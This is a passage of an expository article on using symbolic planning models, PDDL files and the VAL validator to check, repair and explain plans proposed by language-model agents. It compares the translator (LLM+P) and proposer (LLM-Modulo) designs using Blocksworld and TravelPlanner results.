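# Symbolic planning models as verifiers and explainers of language-model agents' plans

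## Plans, planning models and what a validator checks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Classical planning programs use a planning model, which is an explicit description of the states, the actions, the starting situation and the goal. From this description, a computer can work out the result of any plan. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write a plan as text without such a description, but the plan may or may not work. Researchers have therefore tried to combine the two, using a language model to propose a plan and a symbolic planning model to check it step by step and explain why it works or fails.

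### Why reading the plan is a poor check

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model takes in its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, usually by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search for a flight, pay a bill or switch off a server. Some agents choose each call as they go. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studies another common design, in which the agent first writes a step-by-step plan and then turns the steps into tool calls. Either way, the result is a sequence of actions, and whether each action is possible depends on the effects of the earlier ones.

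*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small task that shows why a plan is hard to check by reading it. Two servers share some traffic, and the agent has to gather all of it on the first server and switch off the second. Four calls are enough: detach the second server's traffic, attach it to the first, attach one waiting batch to the first as well, and power off the second. If the power-off comes first, the plan fails immediately, because a server may go offline only when its load is zero. The power-off call is worded the same in both versions, so to find the error a reader has to track each server's load from step to step, along with every other fact on which a later step might depend.

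People judge plans imperfectly even when they are paid for accuracy. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 participants plain-language plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms, and paid a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. Each participant judged two plans from GPT-4o, one correct and one not. They judged 1.52 of the two correctly on average, where guessing would give 1, so they misjudged about one plan in four. In another round, before deciding, participants read whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The average rose to 1.76. Because the verdict and the explanation came together, this result doesn't show how much the explanation helped.

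Plans for everyday tasks seem no easier to judge. He and colleagues had 248 people work with an agent on tasks such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Letting users edit the plan and supervise its execution did not make their trust match the results, and the researchers suspect that plausible but wrong plans misled them. Users also approve actions out of habit. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of that programming agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, though most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

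### Facts, actions, a start and a goal

A program can do the reader's mental work exactly, provided that someone writes down the rules. The simplest way to write them treats a situation as a set of facts. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez et al., 2024) takes its definition of a classical planning task from the planning literature. The task has a finite set of possible facts, and a state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment; all others are false. Each action *a* has three sets of facts. The preconditions, pre(*a*), must be true before the action can happen. The action makes the facts in add(*a*) true and those in del(*a*) false. The task also includes a starting state and a set of goal facts *g*.

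An action is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions. Carrying it out then produces a new state by one rule:

new state = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

The new state is the old state with the deleted facts removed and then the added facts put in. Facts the action does not mention stay the same.

A plan is a sequence of actions, and it is valid if it meets two conditions. Every action must be applicable in the state produced by the actions before it, and the final state must contain every goal fact. A plan that meets the first condition is executable, even if it does not reach the goal. This definition assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, the starting facts are complete, and only the plan's actions change the world.

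### The same thing in PDDL

Drew McDermott and colleagues introduced the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) in 1998 so that entrants to a planning competition could work from common task descriptions. A later round of the competition led to the validator that researchers still use. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes this program and its extensions.

A PDDL model consists of a domain file and a problem file. The domain file defines the kinds of facts and the actions available, with each action's preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal of one task. A planner takes both files and searches for a plan. A validator takes both files and a plan, simulates the plan, and reports whether it is valid.

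The standard teaching example is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table and can hold one block at a time. The domain has four actions. The arm can *pick up* a block from the table or *unstack* it from another block, and it can *put down* the block it holds on the table or *stack* it on another block. The last of these looks like this, with a semicolon marking each comment:

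```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)   ; added
               (not (clear ?y))                    ; deleted
               (not (holding ?x))))                ; deleted
```

The names with question marks are placeholders for any two blocks. To stack *x* on *y*, the arm must be holding *x*, and *y* must be clear, meaning no other block is on it. Afterwards *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, the arm is empty, and *y* is no longer clear. Deleting the fact that *y* is clear is the only thing in the model that prevents the arm from stacking a second block on *y*.

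Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, give a task with five blocks on which GPT-4 failed. The blocks start in a single tower which, from the bottom, runs b1, b2, b4, b3, b5. The goal is to have b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1. As a problem file:

```
(define (problem five-blocks)
  (:domain blocksworld)
  (:objects b1 b2 b3 b4 b5)
  (:init (on-table b1) (on b2 b1) (on b4 b2)
         (on b3 b4) (on b5 b3) (clear b5) (arm-empty))
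  (:goal (and (on b1 b2) (on b3 b5) (on b4 b1))))
```

The goal does not specify where b2 and b5 stand, so three final arrangements satisfy it. The tower b2, b1, b4 can stand next to the tower b5, b3, or either tower can stand on top of the other.

The action (unstack b5 b3) illustrates how the simulation applies the update rule. Its preconditions are that b5 is on b3, b5 is clear and the arm is empty. All three are among the seven starting facts, and the rule deletes them and adds (holding b5) and (clear b3). The new state has six facts, four of which were in the starting state.

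### A plan that fails at its fourth step

GPT-4's 2023 plan had six steps, each moving one block. In the domain above, moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to set it down.

Step 1 moves b5 to the table. The tower is now b1, b2, b4, b3, and b5 stands alone. Step 2 moves b3 onto b5, which makes one of the three goal facts true. Step 3 moves b4 to the table. This leaves three stacks: b2 on b1, b3 on b5, and b4 by itself. Every action so far has been applicable.

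Step 4 moves b2 from b1 onto b5. Its first half goes through, since b2 is clear and the arm is empty, and it leaves this state:

```
(holding b2)
(on-table b1) (clear b1)
(on-table b5) (on b3 b5) (clear b3)
(on-table b4) (clear b4)
```

The second half is (stack b2 b5), which requires (holding b2) and (clear b5). The first is in the state and the second is not, because stacking b3 on b5 deleted it four actions earlier. The plan is invalid, whatever steps 5 and 6 contain. In simplified layout, the end of a validator's report would run:

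```
7  (unstack b2 b1)
   deleting (on b2 b1) (clear b2) (arm-empty)
   adding   (holding b2) (clear b1)
8  (stack b2 b5)
   unsatisfied precondition: (clear b5)
   advice: set (clear b5) to true
```

With no options set, VAL reports only that the plan has failed, and in verbose mode it names the actions that failed. Howey and colleagues added the advice because an action may have many preconditions and fail on just one of them. In their example, a factory machine cannot start processing only because nobody has switched it on. VAL checks each part of the precondition and returns only the parts that the state does not satisfy. It lists every missing condition when all are required, and presents the conditions as alternatives when any one would be enough.

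The advice identifies a missing condition but not how to achieve it. In the five-block case, the better repair is to put b2 on the table instead of on b5, which makes GPT-4's plan valid with no other change. Following the advice would instead mean clearing b5, most obviously by taking b3 off it. But b3 belongs on b5 and could not go back once b2 was there, so the plan would have to move b2 again. Howey and colleagues note that turning advice into a repair is, in the worst case, equivalent to planning, although often only one action could supply the missing condition and the choice is then obvious.

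If step 4 had been possible, the plan would have reached the goal. Step 5 moves b1 onto b2 and step 6 moves b4 onto b1, which leaves b1 on b2, b3 on b5 and b4 on b1, as the goal requires. Someone who compared only the final arrangement with the goal would therefore pass the plan, and so would a validator whose domain file lacked the precondition (clear ?y). The plan's only error is that step 4 does not meet this precondition, although GPT-4's instructions had included the rule that a block can carry only one other.

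Inapplicable actions were also the most common cause of failure in tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who gave four models 40 solvable tasks in five domains and ran every plan through VAL. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans contained an inapplicable action, and these plans made up 89% of all failures. Only 2.5% to 9% of plans were executable but missed the goal. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a cheaper version of each. None was trained for long reasoning, so the rates are no guide to current systems. The results still suggest that when a plan reads well but fails, an inapplicable action is the most likely cause.

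### A plan that succeeds

Liu and colleagues also gave a PDDL version of the task to a classical planner, which returned twelve actions. The table lists these actions in order and shows each stack from bottom to top.

| | Action | Arm holds | Stacks on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| | (start) | nothing | b1 b2 b4 b3 b5 |
| 1 | unstack b5 from b3 | b5 | b1 b2 b4 b3 |
| 2 | put down b5 | nothing | b1 b2 b4 b3 / b5 |
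| 3 | unstack b3 from b4 | b3 | b1 b2 b4 / b5 |
| 4 | stack b3 on b5 | nothing | b1 b2 b4 / b5 b3 |
| 5 | unstack b4 from b2 | b4 | b1 b2 / b5 b3 |
| 6 | put down b4 | nothing | b1 b2 / b5 b3 / b4 |
| 7 | unstack b2 from b1 | b2 | b1 / b5 b3 / b4 |
| 8 | put down b2 | nothing | b1 / b5 b3 / b4 / b2 |
| 9 | pick up b1 | b1 | b5 b3 / b4 / b2 |
| 10 | stack b1 on b2 | nothing | b5 b3 / b4 / b2 b1 |
| 11 | pick up b4 | b4 | b5 b3 / b2 b1 |
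| 12 | stack b4 on b1 | nothing | b5 b3 / b2 b1 b4 |

The planner's first seven actions are the same as GPT-4's. Its eighth puts b2 on the table, and every precondition holds from that action on. The final state contains the three goal facts, so the plan is valid.

The plan is also as short as possible for this task. Every block has to move at least once, and b4 has to move twice because it must leave b2 before b2 can leave b1, and it cannot take its final place until b1 is on b2. The task therefore needs at least six moves of two actions each. A valid plan does not have to be the shortest, so a validator would also accept one that moved b4 back and forth ten times before finishing.

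### Checking a plan and finding one

To check the twelve-action plan, a validator tests twelve sets of preconditions, applies the update rule twelve times and compares the last state with the goal. It goes through the plan once, so a plan twice as long takes roughly twice as many steps to check.

A planner has to find the sequence of actions itself. Several actions are applicable in each state, each leading to a state with several more, and the number of states grows very fast with the number of objects. Five blocks can be arranged on a table in 501 ways, and ten blocks in nearly 59 million. Good planners avoid visiting most of these states, but they can still run out of time. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested three strong classical planners on 360 tasks from eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks,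 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. The best planner solved 234 of the 360 tasks, including 29 of the 45 from Blocksworld. The well-known shortcut for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up, but a general planner starts with only the rules in the domain file.

When a validator rejects a plan, it rules out only that plan, and another may well succeed. Planning takes more work than validation, but a planner that searches exhaustively can, given enough time, establish that no plan exists.

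Language models have also become capable planners. On the same 360 tasks, GPT-3.5 solved none and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than any of the classical planners. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models the PDDL files, allowed no tools, and counted a task as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. One accepted plan, from GPT-5, had 1,729 steps. Hardly anyone would check a plan that long by reading it, but VAL only has to repeat the same small test for each step. Validation is still necessary at this level of performance, since Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for the remaining 115 tasks.

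A validator can also check a plan one action at a time. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues placed VAL between the agent and a simulated environment in the online part of their experiments. Whenever the agent proposed a tool call that would change something, the environment appended it to the actions already carried out and validated the extended sequence. When an agent tried to power off the second server while that server still carried traffic, the environment rejected the call and reported the violated condition, that the load should have been 0 but was 1.

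## Letting a planner solve the task, or letting critics check the plan

A computer can use a planning model to find a plan or to check one, and anyone who adds a language model has to decide which use the system will rely on. In one design, a planner finds the plan, and the language model only translates the user's request into PDDL and the planner's answer back into English. LLM+P is the best-known system of this kind. In the other design, the language model proposes the plan and other programs check it. LLM-Modulo is the best-known framework for this approach.

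The two designs differ in which component chooses the actions, but they are easy to confuse because both combine a language model with planning software, often the same tools. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses the name LLM-Modulo for a pipeline in which the model writes a problem file and a planner finds the moves, which is the LLM+P design.

### The language model as translator

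In LLM+P, GPT-4 reads a task in English and writes the problem file. The planner Fast Downward then uses this file and the domain file to search for a plan, so the language model doesn't choose any of the actions. Finally, GPT-4 puts the plan into English, or a robot carries it out directly.

Liu and colleagues assume that a human expert has already written the domain file, which stays the same for every task in the domain. They also assume that the prompt contains one worked example, a simple task in English with its problem file. Finally, they assume that the request is already known to be a planning task, since LLM+P cannot recognise one.

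The worked example was essential. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a problem file for the five-block task without giving an example, the syntax looked right, but GPT-4 wrote (empty) where the domain file has (arm-empty) and left out the fact that b1 is on the table. The prompt contained only the task in English and a request for the file, so it did not give GPT-4 the names the domain file uses for facts, and a planner cannot use a name that the domain file does not contain. After the researchers added a different five-block task and its problem file as an example, GPT-4 wrote a file that the planner could solve directly.

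They then tested the system on seven domains from past planning competitions, with 20 tasks in each. Fast Downward had 200 seconds per task and used a setting that guarantees any plan it finds is optimal. In domains where this setting ran out of time, they also report results from a faster setting without the guarantee. For comparison, GPT-4 wrote plans on its own, with an example plan in the prompt.

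| Domain | GPT-4 alone, any correct plan | LLM+P, cheapest plan | LLM+P, faster setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% | – |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 0% | 0% | – |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 95% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% | – |
| Termes (building towers from blocks) | 0% | 20% | – |
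| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15% | 10% | 90% |

GPT-4 alone produced correct plans for 24 of the 140 tasks. LLM+P solved 97, counting those from the faster setting. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved none.

The table shows two bottlenecks. In Barman and Tyreworld, GPT-4 translated nearly every task well enough, but the planner took too long to find an optimal plan. In Floortile, GPT-4's translation left out facts about which tiles are connected, so the planner received a task with no solution. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to errors like this one in the problem files. A missing fact that makes the task unsolvable is easy to notice, because the planner returns no plan. Other translation errors are harder to notice, because they leave a task that the planner can solve but the user didn't ask for.

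Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a home robot. The robot had to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away a soup can from a side table along the way. In the plan GPT-4 produced alone, the robot went to the pantry and then came back for the can, at a travel cost of 31. LLM+P found the plan with the lowest travel cost, 22, in which the robot carries the bottle as far as the side table, puts it down to deal with the can, and then picks it up again.

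### The language model as proposer

In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that language models cannot reliably plan or check plans by themselves but are good at guessing. In their framework, LLM-Modulo, the language model therefore guesses a plan and critics check it. The five-block task can illustrate one round of this loop.

The language model reads the task and proposes a plan in English, but many critics need a different format. VAL needs PDDL actions, and a critic that checks timing may need a timeline. Each critic can therefore have its own reformulator, which rewrites the plan in the required format. For VAL, the fourth of GPT-4's six moves, "move b2 from b1 to b5", becomes (unstack b2 b1) followed by (stack b2 b5). A language model can often do this rewriting, and another critic can check the syntax of the result.

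Hard and soft critics then examine the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, which means that every action is applicable, its timing constraints are met, and it stays within its resources. A hard critic can be a validator such as VAL, a simulator, or a set of software tests. Soft critics judge style and preference, for example whether a person watching the robot would understand its behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues allow a language model to act as a soft critic but not as a hard one. The system returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

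A critic that rejects a plan can report only that the plan fails, name one error (here, that b5 is not clear when the arm tries to put b2 on it), or list every error it has found. Some critics also suggest a change. In the robot system that *GAVEL* (2026) describes, the validator only reports errors, and a separate procedure inserts missing actions when the planning model makes the repair obvious. If a grasp fails because the robot is too far away, the procedure adds a step that moves the robot to the object. If the object is in a closed container, the procedure adds steps to go to the container and open it. Only errors without such a repair go back to the language model, which reduces the number of calls to it.

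Repair depends on how much information the feedback contains. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) compared messages in TextWorld, an environment of text adventure games. A bare diagnostic contains only the error, for example that command 1 is not admissible. A fuller message gives the position of the error, the command the model wrote and the commands that would have been admissible there. The fuller message worked much better, and about equally well as prose or as a structured record. Giving the position without the admissible commands was not enough. VAL's advice is somewhere between these two messages, since it names the missing condition but leaves the repair open.

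A controller collects the critiques and turns them into the next prompt. It can pass them on one at a time, have a language model summarise them, or change the prompt so that the next proposal comes from a different part of the space of possible plans. This last method matters when the model keeps proposing variations on the same bad idea. The language model then proposes a new plan, and the loop continues until the hard critics accept a plan or the system reaches its round limit.

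People take part at two points. A domain expert helps build the planning model that the critics use, once per domain, and can have a language model draft the actions and their preconditions. The user fills gaps in the request, once per task. Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately keep people out of the loop because criticising draft after draft would take too much of their time and make it unclear who is planning. They compare the danger to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. A person who knows the solution and keeps objecting until the language model arrives at it has done part of the planning. VAL does not start with a solution, so its objections cannot lead the language model to one in this way.

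### Blocks and parcels, with VAL as the critic

The early evidence for the loop comes from Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on Blocksworld, Logistics and Mystery Blocksworld. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and planes carry them between cities. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the words, so that "pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast". With one example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the Blocksworld tasks, 14% of the Logistics tasks and 4.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld tasks on its first try.

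The researchers took 50 tasks from each domain, all of which GPT-4 had failed. A template turned each plan into PDDL, VAL checked it, and GPT-4 received the errors and tried again, for up to 15 rounds.

| Domain | First try, all tasks | Failed tasks solved with VAL's feedback | Average rounds when solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34.3% | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.68 |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.31 |
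| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

Kambhampati and colleagues later cited these figures as GPT-4's performance with VAL in the loop, without mentioning that all 50 tasks in each domain were ones GPT-4 had already failed. The figures therefore understate the whole system's performance. If the 50 tasks were typical of GPT-4's failures, GPT-4 and VAL together would solve about 88% of Blocksworld, 74% of Logistics and 14% of Mystery Blocksworld.

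The Mystery result shows the limits of a critic. VAL was as accurate with the renamed actions as in ordinary Blocksworld, so it could still reject bad plans. But GPT-4 did worse with the new names, seemingly because its plans depended on what the words usually mean, and it gave VAL few good plans to accept.

In another experiment, the researchers had a planner, LPG, repair GPT-4's flawed plans step by step instead of returning the errors to GPT-4. This fits neither design, since the language model proposes a plan and the planner completes it. Every repaired plan was valid. In Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan, against 15.8 when it started from nothing. In Logistics, it needed 51.3 against 77.5. Starting from GPT-4's plan gave no advantage in Mystery Blocksworld. The repaired plans were also somewhat longer than those LPG built from nothing,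 at 10.8 actions against 8.5 in Blocksworld.

The models behind these results are now outdated. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, which came out a year later, solved 97.8% of the same 600 Blocksworld tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery tasks without any critic.

### Travel plans

Much of the later work uses TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests in plain English. A typical request is for a three-day trip from Washington to Myrtle Beach for one person with a budget of $1,400. The prompt includes the available flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. A plan must meet the stated requirements and follow some commonsense rules that the request leaves out, such as ending in the city where the trip began.

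In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) built the critic loop for this benchmark without using PDDL. Each critic was a small program that tested one rule, such as the budget or the type of room, and a format critic first checked that the others could read the plan. The controller joined all the critics' error messages and added them to the prompt. On 180 requests with up to ten rounds each, the loop raised the success rate of GPT-4-Turbo from 4.4% to 20.6%, and that of GPT-3.5-Turbo from 0% to 5%. They also had GPT-4-Turbo write code for the critics, and found that most of it needed only small corrections.

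A follow-up, *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024), extended the test to four kinds of scheduling: travel planning, trips through several cities, meetings and calendars. The three models it used, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all improved significantly on travel planning. In one travel-planning comparison, the loop solved 15% of the requests. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps, solved 2.2%, and ReAct, which alternates reasoning with actions, solved none.

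The loop performs considerably better when a stronger model proposes the plans. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the loop reached 65% on TravelPlanner with o1-preview in place of GPT-4-Turbo. o1-preview alone solved 10%.

Hao and colleagues took the translating approach, but replaced the planner with a constraint solver, which looks for values of variables that satisfy a set of conditions. The language model first breaks the request into steps in English, for example that the first journey takes place on day 0 and the last on the final day. It then turns each step into code that adds a condition for the solver, guided by three worked examples in the prompt. With either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus as the translator, the system solved 93.3% of the 180 requests. On a further 1,000 requests,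 it solved 90.2% with GPT-4 and 93.9% with Claude 3 Opus. The solver took 38 seconds on average for the requests it solved, and 1.3% of all requests exceeded the 30-minute limit.

At that point the translating design seemed far ahead. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) then reached a similar level without formal translation. Its system, Mind Evolution, keeps a population of complete plans in plain English. A program scores each plan and describes its faults. The language model, acting first as a critic and then as an author, analyses these faults and writes an improved plan, sometimes combining several earlier ones. The cycle repeats until a plan passes or the system has generated about 800 candidates.

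Mind Evolution solved 95.6% of the 180 requests with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, cheap model that solved 5.6% on a single try. Each request took 174 model calls on average and cost 29 cents. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro then solved the remaining eight requests. On other benchmarks, Mind Evolution with Flash solved 94.1% of the test tasks for planning trips through several cities and 83.8% of those for scheduling meetings. The program's written feedback was one of the most important components, raising success on TravelPlanner from 76.1% to 91.1% in a test that added the system's parts one after another.

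| System on TravelPlanner | Language model | Requests solved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.4% |
| Language model alone | o1-preview | 10.0% |
| Critic loop (Gundawar and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 20.6% |
| Critic loop (reported by Hao and colleagues) | o1-preview | 65% |
| Constraint solver (Hao and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 93.3% |
| Mind Evolution (Lee and colleagues) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 95.6% |

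The comparison is not quite fair to the constraint solver. Gundawar and colleagues made their critics from the same rules the benchmark uses to grade the final plans, so a plan that satisfies every critic automatically counts as a success. The program in Mind Evolution also applies the unstated commonsense rules, which the language model learns from the program's feedback. These experiments measure how well a language model searches when someone has already written a perfect checker. In Hao and colleagues' system, the language model had to write the conditions itself and sometimes got them wrong. With GPT-4, the solver returned a plan for 95.0% of the requests, and 93.3% passed the grader. With the weaker Mistral Large, it returned plans for 72.2%, and 66.7% passed.

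### What each design guarantees

A planning system is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it returns a plan whenever one exists.

In LLM-Modulo, soundness comes entirely from the hard critics. Even if the language model proposed plans at random, the system would be sound as long as it returned only plans that the critics had accepted. The framework's main attraction is that nobody has to trust the language model, but the critics have to be reliable. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes a failure that unreliable critics can cause. The critic rejects a valid plan, the language model damages the plan while trying to repair it, and the critic accepts the damaged version. With critics like that, another round can make the result worse, and the share of plans that pass is a poor measure of the share that are valid.

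Completeness depends on what the language model proposes. Suppose it has the same chance *p* of proposing a valid plan in every round, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one valid plan in *n* rounds is then

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

This approaches 1 as *n* grows, unless *p* is zero. On TravelPlanner, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6% of requests in a single try. If every request had a 5.6% chance, 100 independent tries would solve over 99% of them. Lee and colleagues allowed up to 800 independent tries per request and solved only 55.6%, so the chance of success on each try must have been close to zero for most of the remaining 80 requests. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model kept breaking the unstated rules because it had no indication that they existed. Feedback helps because it changes *p* rather than just increasing *n*. Mind Evolution solved nearly all the requests with fewer calls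 than independent sampling had used.

In the translating design, the planner provides both soundness and completeness, but only for the problem file as the language model wrote it. In Floortile, the planner correctly found that the task in the file had no solution, but the user's actual task had one, so the result was no use to the user.

A planner still has an advantage over the loop because it can prove that a task is impossible. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks whose goals no plan could reach. It recognised 27% as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54%, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the rest. A validator would have rejected all the full plans, but after 15 rejections a user would still not know whether the task was impossible or the model had failed to find a plan.

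A solver can also show why a task is impossible. When Hao and colleagues gave their system a request that could not be met, the solver returned a set of conflicting conditions, such as a required direct flight between two cities that have none. The language model then looked up alternatives and suggested how the user could change the request. The researchers tested this on 39 impossible holiday requests with six simulated users, one who agreed to every suggestion and five who each refused to change one particular thing. Averaged over the six, the system reached a feasible plan within 20 rounds in 81.6% of cases. Without the solver, the language model did so in 25.2%, but it had only one round, so the difference is not due to the solver alone.

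### The dispute over the language model's role

Kambhampati and colleagues object that designs like LLM+P use language models only as "glorified translators" that change the format of a task. This wastes the great deal of rough knowledge the models have absorbed about how people do things. They would rather use language models to suggest plans, draft the planning model and list which critics a task needs.

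Their other objection is that a planner can work only on tasks that fit entirely into its input language. If a user cares about cost, timing and whether a day feels rushed, but the planner handles only the first two, the third is left out. In the critic loop, a soft critic can judge whether the day feels rushed while a hard critic checks cost and timing. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to NASA mission planning, in which specialists and programs each check a plan from a different perspective and report that they found no problems. They add that automated programming has never had a ready-made solver and has long relied on proposing and testing candidate programs.

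They also argue that critics are easier to combine than planners. If one program handles budgets and another handles opening hours, a system can use both as critics by running both and returning a plan only if both accept it. Two planners can't be combined this way, because the cheapest itinerary may not fit the opening hours. Somebody has to write a single model with both sets of rules, in a language that one planner accepts. The logic is hard to fault, but the experimental support is thin. When Gundawar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on 180 requests, the loop solved 2.8% (about five) with only the commonsense critics, 1.6% (about three) with only the critics for stated requirements, and 1.1% (about two) with only the format critic. With all the critics, it solved 5% (about nine).

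Kambhampati and colleagues concede, however, that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient if it can handle the task. In tests by Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues on 600 small Blocksworld tasks, the planner Fast Downward solved every task, taking 0.12 seconds on average. o1-preview took about 40 seconds per task and failed on 2.2% of them. Obfuscating the names didn't affect the planner, but o1-preview then took twice as long and solved little more than half of the tasks.

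An optimal planner can also prove that no better plan exists. A validator cannot, so it would accept GPT-4's suboptimal plan for the home robot. Lee and colleagues had the same problem with their meeting tasks, where the aim is to schedule as many meetings as possible. Their program could not tell whether a schedule was the best one, so they let every search run to its limit, which took an average of 406 model calls per task.

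The argument that planners need less computation has become weaker for large tasks. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with two classical planners, Fast Downward and OPTIC, on Blocksworld and Grippers tasks of increasing size, chosen to be hard for classical planners, with a limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 tasks in each domain, in about 102 seconds on average. Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers, and OPTIC solved 22 and 31. The results of Corrêa and colleagues on larger competition-style tasks support the same conclusion. A planner still needs far less computation for small tasks, but beyond a certain size a good language model can find plans that a general planner misses, and a validator can check them with very little computation. Some of the best recent evidence for the LLM-Modulo design therefore contradicts its original premise that language models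 cannot plan.

Translation can even get in the way of a model that plans well. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a pipeline in which language-model agents write the PDDL and a planner solves it. On the Tower of Hanoi, the pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 73% to 91%. On Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes a box along a corridor, the effect depended on the model:

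| Model | Alone | With the PDDL pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 68% |

Both GPT models did better with the pipeline, while both Gemini models, which had been much better at the puzzle to begin with, did worse. The most likely explanation is that translating a task and solving it are separate skills, and that the pipeline makes the result depend on how well the model translates the task instead of how well it solves it. Monti and colleagues also found only modest gains when models wrote just the problem files for similar corridors and people wrote the domain file.

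### A planner with a critic attached

Recent systems that translate tasks for a planner have begun to use critics as well. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes both the domain file and the problem file from an English description, without an expert's help. VAL checks the syntax of every edit, and Fast Downward tries to solve the task and reports what prevented a solution if it fails. Much like a programming agent, the agent decides for itself what to repair next, for up to 50 steps.

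A plan from Fast Downward shows only that the PDDL files have a solution, and the files may still describe the wrong task. PDDLCoder therefore includes a critic, a second language model that receives the plan and the original English description. Laule and colleagues withhold the PDDL files from the critic so that it checks whether the plan makes sense in the situation described, rather than whether it agrees with the files. In one of their domains, a robot moves coloured rings between pegs, and the plans often involve taking a ring from underneath another one. This is impossible, but the description doesn't include that fact. The critic can detect the problem, and the agent then adds the missing precondition to the domain file.

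PDDLCoder produced working plans for 89.6% of 106 tasks from four domains, with plans of up to 557 steps. The same language models planning directly reached 74.5% at best, and Laule and colleagues' adaptations of earlier translating systems reached 45.3%. The researchers ran every final plan in a separate simulated environment that the agent never had access to, so the score does not rely on the agent's own files to judge the plans, and errors in those files count against the agent.

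When a critic objects in LLM-Modulo, the language model changes the plan, whereas in PDDLCoder the agent changes the planning model and the planner computes a new plan from it. PDDLCoder's critic is itself a language model, so its approval carries no guarantee.

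## Whether a language model can check its own plans

If language models could check plans reliably, there would be little point in writing a planning model for a validator to use. The argument that they cannot comes mainly from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University:

1. Language models often propose invalid plans.
2. They often fail to notice that a plan is invalid.
3. Asking them to criticise and revise their own plans does not fix this.
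4. So the check has to come from outside the language model.

In 2023 there was good evidence for all three premises. Models have since become much better at planning and, with the right instructions, at checking, so each premise now needs qualifying. The conclusion still holds for anyone who has to rely on a particular plan, but it depends less than it used to on how often models fail.

### How often plans are invalid

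In the 2023 tests by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, GPT-4 produced plans that ran without errors and reached the goal only about 12% of the time, averaged over the domains. GPT-3, after further training on 1,000 solved Blocksworld tasks, produced such plans about 20% of the time in that domain.

A year later, o1-preview solved nearly all of the small Blocksworld tasks, those with three to five blocks. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues then gave it 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks, each needing at least 20 steps. It solved 23.6% of them, mostly tasks whose shortest plans had fewer than 28 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 34 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks in tests by Corrêa and colleagues, which included tasks with far more than 20 blocks.

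Success also depends on what things are called, which makes no difference to a validator. Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their 360 tasks with a random string and tested the models again:

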